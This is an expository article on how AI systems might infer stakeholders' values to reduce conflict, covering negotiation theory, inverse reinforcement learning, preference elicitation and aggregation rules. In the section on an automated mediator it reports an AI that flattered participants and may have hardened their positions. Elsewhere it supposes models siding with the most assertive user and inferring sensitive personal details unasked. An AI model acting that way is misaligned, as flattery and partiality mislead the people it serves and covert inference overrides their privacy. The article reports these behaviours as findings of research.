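# Inferring stakeholders' values to reduce conflict in AI-mediated interaction

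## Values, stakeholders and conflict

Value inference is the task of working out what matters to people, and how much, from what they say and do. An AI system might do this for a single user, but the task is harder in AI-mediated interaction, where the system serves several people at once, mediates between them, or acts among them. The system's stakeholders are these people and anyone else its actions affect. For example, a neighbour who can hear a household's smart speaker through the wall is a stakeholder, even though she never gives it commands.

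Stakeholders often want things they can't all have. The hope behind value inference is that many of these conflicts are less fundamental than they look, because people ask for one thing while caring about another, and seldom care about everything equally. A system that knew what each person cared about could look for an arrangement in which everyone gives up little that matters to them and gains a lot.

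### Positions, preferences and values

Writers on negotiation had the same idea long before anyone tried it with software. *Getting to Yes*, a handbook by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, tells negotiators to look behind positions for interests. A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the concern that makes them demand it. *Six Guidelines for “Getting to Yes”*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a homeowner who declares that he won't allow development, when his actual worry may be noise, the character of the neighbourhood or the price of his house. A developer who knows only his position can only push against it, but if she learns that he is worried about noise, she can address that, for example by moving a loading bay.

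A preference is a person's ranking of particular options, such as 21 degrees over 24. A value is a more abstract aim, such as safety or freedom, that guides a person's choices in many situations. One preference can rest on several values, and people with different values can share a preference, so inferring one from the other is risky. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) gives the example of citizens choosing between subsidy policies for solar panels. A citizen picks a policy that seems to serve both sustainability and economic efficiency, then justifies the choice by efficiency alone. The language software may have misread the justification, or the citizen may be inconsistent, as people often are between what they profess and what they do. The paper's methods give priority to the stated reasons, which is both a technical decision and a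 judgment about whether to believe what people say over what they choose.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an AI system might try to follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and values. He is wary of relying on behaviour, because many different aims can explain the same action and because people in poor circumstances may adapt by asking for less. In a shared flat, a system that learned only from behaviour would tend to favour whoever was used to getting their way. Gabriel also uses "interest" to mean what is objectively good for a person, whereas negotiators use it to mean the reason behind a person's demand. If a smoker bargains for use of the balcony, a negotiator would say their interest is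 in being able to smoke at home, though giving up would be in their interest in Gabriel's sense.

### Identification, estimation, aggregation

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to the situation. Estimation finds how each stakeholder ranks them. Aggregation combines the individual rankings into a ranking for the group.

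Identifying stakeholders' values is necessary because general lists of human values are too broad for most decisions, and because priorities change with context. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Even people reading the same text find different values in it. In her bachelor's thesis, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, Singh (2026) had two coders mark the values, the clashes between values and the points of agreement in six scripted discussions of public safety. Together they marked 84 items, and only 28 appeared on both lists. Some of the mismatch was oversight, since after discussion the coders kept 86% of the items that only the first had marked. But they kept just 23% of those that only the second had marked. It is hard to judge a machine against human annotations when two careful readers have to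 negotiate them.

Values are hard to estimate because, as Liscio and colleagues point out, questionnaires draw incomplete and hypothetical answers, while actions alone leave the values behind them implicit. The researchers therefore want systems to use both what people do and the reasons they give, alongside techniques such as inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward a person is pursuing from their actions. Combining several people's preferences into one decision then requires an aggregation rule, and different rules favour different people.

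The three steps help locate mistakes. Liscio and colleagues imagine a stakeholder called Amber, who joins an online consultation on COVID-19 rules and whose inferred values are far from the group's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, which is a fault of identification. The software may have misread her behaviour, which is a fault of estimation. Or she may dispute the picture of the group, in which case the aggregation needs checking. The inferences may also be correct and Amber in a minority, in which case better inference won't remove the disagreement. The framework is a proposal from a conference track for speculative ideas, and Liscio and colleagues don't test whether following it reduces conflict.

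### A household, a dispute and a motorway

A household assistant is the most familiar setting. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of simulated homes in which the occupants' commands grow shorter as they get used to the assistant. For example, a request for 26 degrees in the bedroom at ten o'clock becomes a request to take care of the air conditioner. The assistant then has to know who is speaking, because family members find different temperatures comfortable. All ten language models tested did substantially worse on the short commands.

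Knowing what each person finds comfortable still doesn't settle what to do when two people in the same room want different things. *MAP* (2025), on assistants for several users, includes a care robot instructed to serve residents in alphabetical order whenever their wishes conflict. This rule resolves conflicts without any knowledge of the residents' values, but it consistently disadvantages those whose names come late in the alphabet. Having no rule may be worse. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues observe that language models learn from conversations with one user, and that the usual interfaces combine several people's messages into that single user's turn. They argue that without an explicit rule for arbitrating, a model may side with whoever writes most assertively.

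A mediator's job is to deal with the conflict itself. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studies mediation in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the wrong jersey arrived and wants a refund, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue about the refund, the two reviews and who should apologise, while an AI system or a paid crowd worker with no mediation training follows the chat and offers suggestions.

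A self-driving car joining a motorway can't ask a driver already in the lane whether they will open a gap, so it has to predict this from the movement of the traffic. Researchers often do this with social value orientation, which *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines as the degree of someone's egoism or altruism towards others. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) describes two drivers who both dislike the effort of braking and steering. The egoistic driver ignores the merging car and holds the lane at a constant speed, while the prosocial driver also counts the other car's benefit and slows down or changes lane. The car infers only one trait, which is much less than a set of values, but that trait directly affects whether two vehicles compete for the same stretch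 of road.

### Ana and Ben

This example shows where the expected benefit comes from. Ana and Ben share a flat and disagree about three issues. Each divides 100 points among the issues, giving more points to those that matter more to them.

| Issue | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet in the evenings | 60 | 10 |
| Having guests | 10 | 60 |
| Who does the chores | 30 | 30 |

Suppose that each issue can go entirely Ana's way, entirely Ben's way, or anywhere in between, and that each flatmate earns points in proportion. A flatmate's points add up to their utility, a number expressing how good an outcome is for them. Splitting every issue down the middle gives Ana 30 + 5 + 15 = 50 points and Ben 5 + 30 + 15 = 50. If Ana instead gets her way on quiet, Ben gets his on guests, and they split only the chores, Ana gets 60 + 0 + 15 = 75 and Ben gets 0 + 60 + 15 = 75. Their combined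 total rises from 100 to 150. The extra 50 points are the joint gain, which arises because each conceded what mattered less to them.

If Ben had the same weights as Ana, the gain would disappear. Quiet would be worth 60 to both, so every point Ana gained on it would be a point Ben lost, and the same would hold for guests and chores. The earlier trade would leave Ana with 75 and Ben with 25, and any other division of the three issues would also total 100. The most that trading can add is half the sum of the differences between their weights on each issue, which is (50 + 50 + 0) / 2 = 50 in the first case and 0 in the second. Trades are possible because priorities differ, so two people who care most about the same thing can be the hardest to help in this way.

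Integrative potential measures how far the parties' priorities differ, and so how much joint gain a trade could bring. Hale and Gratch calculate it as one minus the cosine similarity of the parties' lists of weights, where cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. Identical lists score 0, and lists with no issue in common score 1. Ana and Ben score 0.54, but in the jersey dispute the refund mattered most to both sides. The buyer put 57 points on getting it and the average seller put 38.9 on refusing it, and the same formula applied to the average weights gives only about 0.08. Individual sellers varied a good deal, so some of the disputes had more to trade.

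A mediator doesn't need exact weights. If it estimated Ana's as 45, 25 and 30, it would still find that quiet matters more to her than to Ben, and it would propose the right trade. But if it mixed up the two flatmates, it would give Ana the guests and Ben the quiet, leaving each with 25 points. Splitting every issue evenly, without knowing anything about their values, would give each of them 50.

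The arithmetic also assumes that the issues are separate and the weights are known. But Ben's guests are likely to disturb Ana's quiet, and Ana and Ben may hide or distort their weights to get a better deal (the problem of private information). The arithmetic can also miss solutions that depend on their underlying interests. Suppose both put 60 points on quiet, Ana because she goes to bed at ten and Ben because he sleeps in after late shifts. They want quiet at different hours, so there may be little conflict, but a mediator would learn this only by asking why each of them wants quiet.

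### From a good guess to less conflict

Value inference reduces conflict only if four steps succeed, and each can fail even when the one before it succeeds. First, the inference must be accurate. Second, someone must use it to find a better option than those already being considered. Third, the people concerned must accept that option. Fourth, their conflict must then be smaller than it would have been without the inference.

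*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) shows how this can happen in a dispute much like Ana and Ben's. In the study, 38 students prepared for an argument with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a professional human one. The AI was better at inferring what the students wanted, with a root-mean-square error (roughly, the size of a typical miss) of 0.61 against 0.95 for the humans. Yet the students who had talked to it rated the disputed issues as more important than before, by 0.20 on a five-point scale, while ratings fell by 0.36 after a talk with a human. Bergen and Kraus connect this with flattery, as 36.6% of the AI's messages contained something affirming, about twice the human rate. The groups were small and nobody went on to negotiate, so we don't know whether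 the higher ratings would have prevented an agreement. The AI couldn't have proposed a trade in any case, because it was designed to have no information about the other roommates' wishes.

Hale and Gratch's experiment starts roughly where that one stops, by giving mediators the weights that both sides had entered. It therefore tests what mediators can do with such knowledge, not whether they can acquire it. Even these weights were unreliable. When participants restated their priorities after the dispute, the two rankings correlated at only 0.58 on average, whether because people had changed their minds or because they had answered carelessly.

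In one of the published conversations, a human mediator suggests a refund in exchange for the jersey. Both parties agree, but the seller also wants an apology, which the buyer refuses to give without an admission of fault. The seller then says he doesn't negotiate with customers like this, and the dispute ends with no deal. Disputes of this kind start from a perceived wrong, and a party who feels wronged may turn down a deal that scores well on their own points. A party can also accept a deal and stay resentful, as Ben might toward Ana after signing the trade.

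### How studies measure conflict

Researchers use several measures of conflict, and one can rise while another falls. The simplest is the impasse rate, the share of negotiations or disputes that end without agreement. It is easy to count but doesn't measure how well an agreement serves each party. If Ana gave in on all three issues, the flatmates would avoid an impasse, but she would get nothing she wanted.

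Hale and Gratch measured hostility in what people said to each other by having a language model rate the emotions in every message, then adding up anger, fear and sadness. In a sample of messages, the model's ratings correlated with human judgements at 0.58 for anger but only 0.03 for fear, so the anger score is a more reliable measure than the total.

Group discussions may not involve a deal, so researchers compare how divided members' views are before and after. Singh cites Tessler and colleagues' finding that AI mediators left groups less divided than human mediators did. Researchers measure satisfaction with questionnaires. Bergen and Kraus draw theirs from the Subjective Value Inventory, which covers how people feel about the terms they got, their own performance, the fairness of the process and their relationship with the other side.

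Finally, joint gain is the sum of both parties' points, as with Ana and Ben. It doesn't show how the parties split the total, and it depends on how a study scores failed negotiations. Hale and Gratch give both sides zero when someone walks away, so a mediator who only kept people from walking away would raise the average without finding any trades.

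## Inferring one person's values

Before a mediator can propose the trade between Ana and Ben, it has to find out that quiet matters more to Ana than guests do. It can watch what she does, ask her to compare options, or read the reasons she gives. Each method needs an assumption about how a person's values affect what they do or say, and if that assumption is wrong, the mediator can end up confident in a wrong answer.

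### Working backwards from actions

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a reward and searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem by starting with optimal behaviour and searching for a reward that would make it optimal. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step action that consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

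For a driver, the states might be stretches of road and the actions might be turns at junctions. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm takes the map and the driver's turns, and looks for a reward that would make those turns the best available. The reward might add points for fast roads and subtract them for sharp left turns.

People make mistakes, as when drivers miss turnings or flatmates agree to things they later regret, so many later methods use a noisy-choice model. In this model, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). The number β (beta) measures how reliably they pick what is better for them. When β is 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose what is worse for them.

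*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines this model with Bayes' rule. The method starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward a probability before any actions are observed. Each observed action then raises the probability of the rewards that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others. When an action has later consequences, the utility in the formula is the total reward the person can expect from taking it and acting optimally from then on.

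### Updating on Ana's choice

Suppose the mediator knows that Ana gives the chores 30 points, and thinks it equally likely that she gives quiet 60 and guests 10, or quiet 10 and guests 60. Ana can have her way on either quiet or guests, and she picks quiet.

If quiet is worth 60, the model gives this choice a probability of exp(60β) / (exp(60β) + exp(10β)), which is about 0.92 when β is 0.05. If quiet is worth 10, the probability is about 0.08. The mediator began at even odds, so its belief that quiet matters more to her rises from 0.5 to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.08) = 0.92. With a different β, the same choice would lead to a different belief.

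| β | Chance she picks quiet if it is worth 60 | Chance she picks quiet if it is worth 10 | Belief that quiet is worth 60, after she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

With β at 0.01, Ana would have to choose quiet five times in a row before the belief reached 0.92. Overestimating β is risky. If she prefers quiet but her true β is 0.01, she will pick guests 38% of the time. A mediator that assumed a β of 0.05 and saw her pick guests once would be 92% sure of the wrong weights.

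Observing more choices corrects for random mistakes, but it makes a habit look like a preference. If Ana finds it hard to say no, she may agree to guests three evenings in a row even though she would rather have quiet. With β at 0.05, the mediator would then calculate odds of about 1,800 to 1 that she values having guests more than quiet.

Even a weak belief can be worth acting on. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a system unsure of the reward does best, on average, by acting on the mean of the candidate rewards, each weighted by its probability. At a belief of 0.62, Ana's mean weights are 41 for quiet and 29 for guests. A mediator choosing between the earlier trade and an even split should propose the trade, because its expected value to her is about 56 points, compared with 50 for the split.

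The mediator could also ask her first. If she answered truthfully, it would propose the trade when that suited her and the even split when it didn't, and her expected points would rise to about 66. At a belief of 0.92, asking would add only about two points, so asking helps much more when the evidence is weak.

### From single choices to whole routes

Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. The simulated agents either hadn't finished learning their task or planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the agents' rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The researchers could measure the error exactly because they wrote the rewards themselves, but nobody has a record of Ana's true weights.

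Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the noisy-choice idea to whole sequences of actions, so that a sequence becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. Many probability distributions can fit the observed behaviour, and they choose the one with the most entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond the data. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group trained a model of route preferences on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. The model predicts the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip.

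The maximum-entropy method's routes matched the drivers' by 78.8% on average, compared with 72.4% for a rule based only on expected travel time, according to results reproduced in University of Toronto course slides. The learned preferences for road types, lanes and turns improved the prediction, but wanting to arrive soon already explained most of it. A model can therefore predict a driver's routes well while capturing little of what the driver cares about.

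### Why behaviour doesn't settle the matter

Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits anything a person does, because it makes every action equally good. More plausible alternatives are common too. Ramachandran and Amir describe a problem with four states in which a person keeps taking an action that could lead to any of three of them. The person may be trying to reach any one of the three. This ambiguity is one reason Ramachandran and Amir prefer to assign probabilities to the possible rewards instead of giving a single answer.

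Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the order of a person's preferences. Other ambiguity goes away when the observer sees the person in new circumstances. If Ana keeps her evenings quiet during the working week, she may like quiet or may only need the sleep. Watching her on holiday would help show which.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that a person maximises reward while keeping their choices somewhat random, much as in the noisy-choice model. An observer can then recover the reward, up to a constant, from the person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains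 that behaviour in a single environment leaves as many numbers in the reward undetermined as there are states.

These results assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

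If Ana always picks quiet, she may like quiet and choose well, like guests and reliably choose against her own wishes, or want nothing in particular and pick quiet anyway. The noisy-choice model has the same problem, since reversing the signs of both her weights and β leaves every prediction unchanged. A mediator that initially assigned equal probability to β being 0.05 or −0.05 would stay at even odds about her weights however often she chose quiet. One that began 90% sure that β was positive could never become more than 90% sure that she preferred quiet, because that limit comes from its initial assumptions about her and not from her choices.

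Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify a person's values by the common rule of preferring the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Any account of Ana must reproduce her behaviour, and the account on which she wants nothing and just acts as she does contains hardly anything else, so it is among the shortest. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to a program, so the account on which Ana likes quiet and chooses well is about as simple as the one on which she likes guests and chooses badly.

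A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic account would have to specify by how much.

The proofs show that the absurd accounts are among the simplest, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that realistic accounts are much more complex is a conjecture. It rests on informal arguments, for instance that people disagree about what counts as rational and that many have tried and failed to find a simple theory of it. The conjecture matters less for the reversed account, which is about as simple as the true one however complex the true one is. A system that adopted the reversed account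 would try to give Ana as many noisy evenings as it could.

Collecting more data doesn't help distinguish the two accounts, because the observer in this argument already knows exactly what the person would do in every state. The person's behavior in a new environment would fit the reversed account just as well as the original.

Yet people make such judgments about each other all the time, and often agree. If Ana says she would love to have friends over but never invites any, Ben will probably conclude that she puts things off. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They think a machine would need some of these built in, though perhaps only a few.

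### Making assumptions about mistakes

One option is to model particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann point to work by Evans and colleagues that estimates a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues try the more ambitious approach of learning the biases from data.

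A known bias can make a person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes within reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't learn from the move which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks falling and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more from this person than from the rational one. Without that knowledge, the observer may conclude that the person isn't afraid of falling.

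No model of a person's mistakes will be exact, so the effect of small errors matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under various simulated biases, small errors in the model of the person didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This held where certain conditions on the model were likely to be met, and under those conditions improving the model should also improve the inferred reward. The result is encouraging if we already have a roughly correct model of how Ana decides, but it doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of how to get one.

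### Letting the person teach

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes an opportunity, because someone who wants help has a reason to show what they want. They note that making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a worse way to teach it than explaining the steps, showing it where the spare coffee is, and letting it try.

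"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the situation as a two-player game, now often called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is, though both know the initial probability of each possible reward. They act, watch each other and adjust. Because the robot receives the human's reward, it has a reason to learn what that reward is, and the human has a reason to teach it. A robot that simply copied the reward it inferred from someone's morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself, but the robot in this game always aims to serve the person.

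In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers only that θ is above 0.5. If it initially considered every value of θ equally likely, its best response is to make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, for a total of 47.84. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 1. A robot that infers from this that she is nearly indifferent makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of her own output by 0.04 but increases the total by 3.16.

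An algorithm that models her as acting alone would misread this lesson, because making one of each would then be a mistake. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes similar behaviour in a simulated cooking task, where the human sometimes waits because picking up the wrong ingredient could confuse the robot about which recipe she wants. Waiting would be pointless if she were cooking alone. The pair did better when the robot could interpret such signals than when it used standard inverse reinforcement learning.

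All this assumes that the person wants the system to know her true values, which is reasonable when the system serves only her. A mediator also serves Ben, so Ana might do better by exaggerating how much she cares about the chores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot serving several people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension.

Asking people about their values provides new evidence, but someone still has to decide how far to trust even honest answers. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

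### Comparing options

In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two options they prefer, which is easier than giving exact weights. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning such answers into utilities, gives the probability of preferring A to B as exp(u_A) / (exp(u_A) + exp(u_B)), where u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two options. This is the noisy-choice model with two options and β absorbed into the utilities, so the same assumption about mistakes applies.

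Asking has an advantage over watching because the mediator can choose informative questions. Suppose the mediator has worked out that Ana prefers quiet to guests, but doesn't know whether her weights for quiet, guests and chores are 60, 10 and 30 or 45, 25 and 30. Asking her to choose between quiet and guests again won't help much, because both sets of weights favour quiet. The mediator should ask whether she would rather get her way on quiet, or on guests and chores together. With the first set of weights, she compares 60 points with 40, so at a β of 0.05 the chance that she picks quiet is 0.73. With the second, she compares 45 with 55, and the chance is 0.38.

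Comparisons can also teach a system what a value means in a particular setting. Ana and Ben may both want a considerate flatmate, but Ana may mean someone who is quiet after ten and Ben someone who washes up promptly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns these meanings separately. The method starts from a list of value labels and learns a grounding for each one, which measures how well an action or situation serves that value. It then learns each person's value system, meaning the weights they put on the values. Each value has its own reward, and a person's overall reward is the weighted sum. A system that learned a single undivided reward might predict Ana's behaviour just as well, but it couldn't tell her which value she seemed to be acting on.

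The researchers tested the method on two simulated cases. In the first, which involves firefighters, the difficulty is learning what the values mean. In the second, drivers choose routes through a network modelled on Shanghai's roads, and the weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated. If the safest road were usually also the most comfortable, people with quite different priorities would choose the same routes.

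The weighted sum is a strong assumption because it implies that enough of one value can always make up for the loss of another. Some people would refuse such a trade no matter how much they gained.

### Adding the reasons people give

People can make the same choice because of different values, and their written reasons can reveal the difference. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio et al.) applies this idea to data from a 2020 consultation in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six energy policies, and 876 explained at least one of their choices. Annotators had marked the values in those explanations. The study used the five most frequent, which were cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

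The simplest method infers values only from choices. Using a table of which values are relevant to which policies, it scores each value by adding up the points a person gave to the relevant policies. If someone gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, self-determination, which is relevant to the first, second and fifth, scores 10 + 20 + 0 = 30. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six policies, so it scores 100 for everyone, and the method ranked it first or tied for first for every participant.

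Each person's explanations can be used to correct the table for that person. If someone supports a policy and mentions only cooperation, the method stops treating any unmentioned, higher-ranked value as a reason for supporting that policy, then recalculates their ranking. This gives stated reasons priority over choices. A milder version uses the explanations only to break ties.

To judge the results, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and decided which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the best combination of methods matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as estimates from the choices alone. Counting the values in the explanations worked almost as well, so the choices added little.

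The benchmark was weak, however, because the two evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants themselves. The study therefore shows that using people's reasons brings a program's estimate of someone's values closer to an outside reader's, in cases where two readers agree.

The researchers also designed a system that asks some participants whether a language model has correctly labeled the values in their explanations. It picks the participants whose choices imply a ranking of values most different from the one their explanations imply. The experiment used stored annotations in place of participants' answers. Choosing people this way improved the estimates no more than choosing them at random.

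One likely reason is that the rule tended to select people who had written little, and their few explanations left most values tied. The simulation also did not model people reflecting and changing their choice when asked about an inconsistency, which the researchers hope might happen.

### Reading values from text and conversation

Early programs for inferring values from text counted words that a dictionary linked to each value, and later ones learned from examples that people had labelled. The energy study used the later kind of model, which reached an F1 score of 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Large language models can attempt the task without special training, and recent research has begun to test what they can infer about individuals.

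*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) evaluates two widely used models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit. Predictions of a user's political alignment became substantially more accurate when the researchers combined predictions from many of the user's posts and gave more weight to those the model was confident about. Predictions were also more accurate for posts on subjects close to politics and posts from forums with many politically active users.

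Combining clues helps in Ana's example because five independent clues, each strong enough to justify a belief of 0.62, together justify one of 0.92. But if a model takes her sarcasm literally, it may do so in every message, and combining the messages will increase its confidence in the wrong answer. Political alignment is also a coarse trait, since two people who vote the same way can want very different things from a flatmate.

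*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, a 2025 paper, criticizes earlier evaluations for relying largely on synthetic text or on labels from crowd workers. It instead gives three models transcripts of semi-structured interviews and compares their estimates with the speakers' scores on a validated personality questionnaire. Personality isn't the same as values, since a tidy person may care little about who does the chores, but the design would suit research on values. It compares the models' estimates with what people report about themselves, as Bergen and Kraus did with their AI mediator, rather than with a stranger's interpretation of their words.

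*AI and My Values* (2026) studies how well users think language models extract, embody and explain their values after casual conversations. Users can spot errors that no annotator could. But they may also accept a description because it is flattering, or vague enough to fit anyone, so their approval is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a choice the model hasn't seen.

The same paper cites a finding by Staab and colleagues that language models infer sensitive personal details from ordinary text almost as well as people do, at a fraction of the cost. A mediator with access to Ana's messages could therefore form a view of her without asking her anything, and she would have no chance to correct it.

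## Combining values that conflict

Suppose a third flatmate, Clara, has moved in with Ana and Ben. The three are choosing among house agreements X, Y and Z, and the mediator has correctly estimated how many points each agreement is worth to each flatmate. If they fail to agree, everyone gets 0 points. The mediator still can't tell which agreement is best for the household, because that depends on the aggregation rule.

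### Five rules and three options

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utilities and picks the option with the largest total. The egalitarian rule picks the option in which the worst-off person does best. The Nash product rule multiplies together each person's gain compared with having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product.

Majority rule and the Borda rule use only the order in which people rank the options. Majority rule compares options two at a time and picks one that wins every comparison. The Borda rule gives an option one point each time someone ranks another option below it, and picks the option with the most points.

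| Option | Ana | Ben | Clara | Sum | Lowest | Product | Majority contests won | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 90 | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 4 | 216 | 1 | 3 |

The utilitarian rule picks X, the egalitarian rule picks Y, and the Nash product picks Z. Majority rule and the Borda rule both pick X, because Ana and Ben rank it first.

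Choosing X over Z adds one point to the total but takes Clara from 4 points to 1. Choosing Y over Z gives Clara one more point but takes four from Ana and one from Ben. Majority rule and the Borda rule can't account for the sizes of these gains and losses. If X were worth −100 to Clara, both rules would still pick X, while the utilitarian rule would switch to Z.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule sometimes produces no winner. If Ana ranked the options X, Y, Z, Ben ranked them Y, Z, X, and Clara ranked them Z, X, Y, then two of the three would prefer X to Y, two would prefer Y to Z, and two would prefer Z to X. So whichever agreement they signed, two flatmates would want to replace it with the same alternative.

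The Borda rule avoids such cycles, but adding options that nobody would choose can change its winner. If we add two bad agreements, V and W, to the rankings in the table, Ana and Ben might put both at the bottom, while Clara might put them below Y and Z but above X. X would then score 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 and Z would score 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so Z would win. Nobody has changed their mind about X or Z, and X would still beat every other option in a majority vote.

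Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can avoid every problem of this sort. His theorem covers rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions: when everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees; the group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and there is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

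The theorem assumes that people might rank the options in any order, but in some disputes the rankings follow a pattern. If the flatmates are setting a thermostat, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, majority votes don't cycle. The middle person's favourite temperature beats every alternative.

Arrow also assumed that a rule uses only the rankings. His result does not apply to the utilitarian and egalitarian rules because they use more information, which a mediator may not have.

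### Comparing one person's points with another's

The table is based on the assumption that a point is worth the same to everyone. Ana's choices can show how she trades quiet against guests, but not how many of Clara's points one of hers is worth, a difficulty known as the problem of interpersonal comparison.

The inference methods in the previous section can make it harder to combine people's values fairly. In a Bradley-Terry model, the reliability parameter β is absorbed into the utilities, so someone who answers consistently gets larger estimated utilities than someone who wavers, even if both care equally. A system that added up those utilities would give the more consistent person more influence.

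For example, if all of Clara's points are multiplied by ten, X, Y and Z are worth 10, 50 and 40 to her. Her ranking is the same, but the totals are now 29, 60 and 55, so the utilitarian rule switches from X to Y. The lowest scores are now 9, 5 and 6, so the egalitarian rule switches from Y to X. The Nash product still picks Z, because every product is ten times as large as before.

A common remedy is to give everyone the same budget, as with Ana and Ben's 100 points each. This gives each person an equal say, but it also treats them as having the same amount at stake. A flatmate who will lose sleep over the decision gets 100 points, and so does one who is only mildly annoyed. Someone has to decide whether that is fair, because data about their choices can't settle it.

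One reason to use the Nash product is that rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change which agreement maximises it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable bargain. No alternative should make someone better off without making someone else worse off. People in identical positions should get the same. Rescaling one person's utilities shouldn't change the outcome, and neither should removing options that weren't chosen. If the parties can also agree to a lottery between options, the only solution that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of their gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. In the flatmates' case it is still Z, since no lottery over the three agreements has a larger product.

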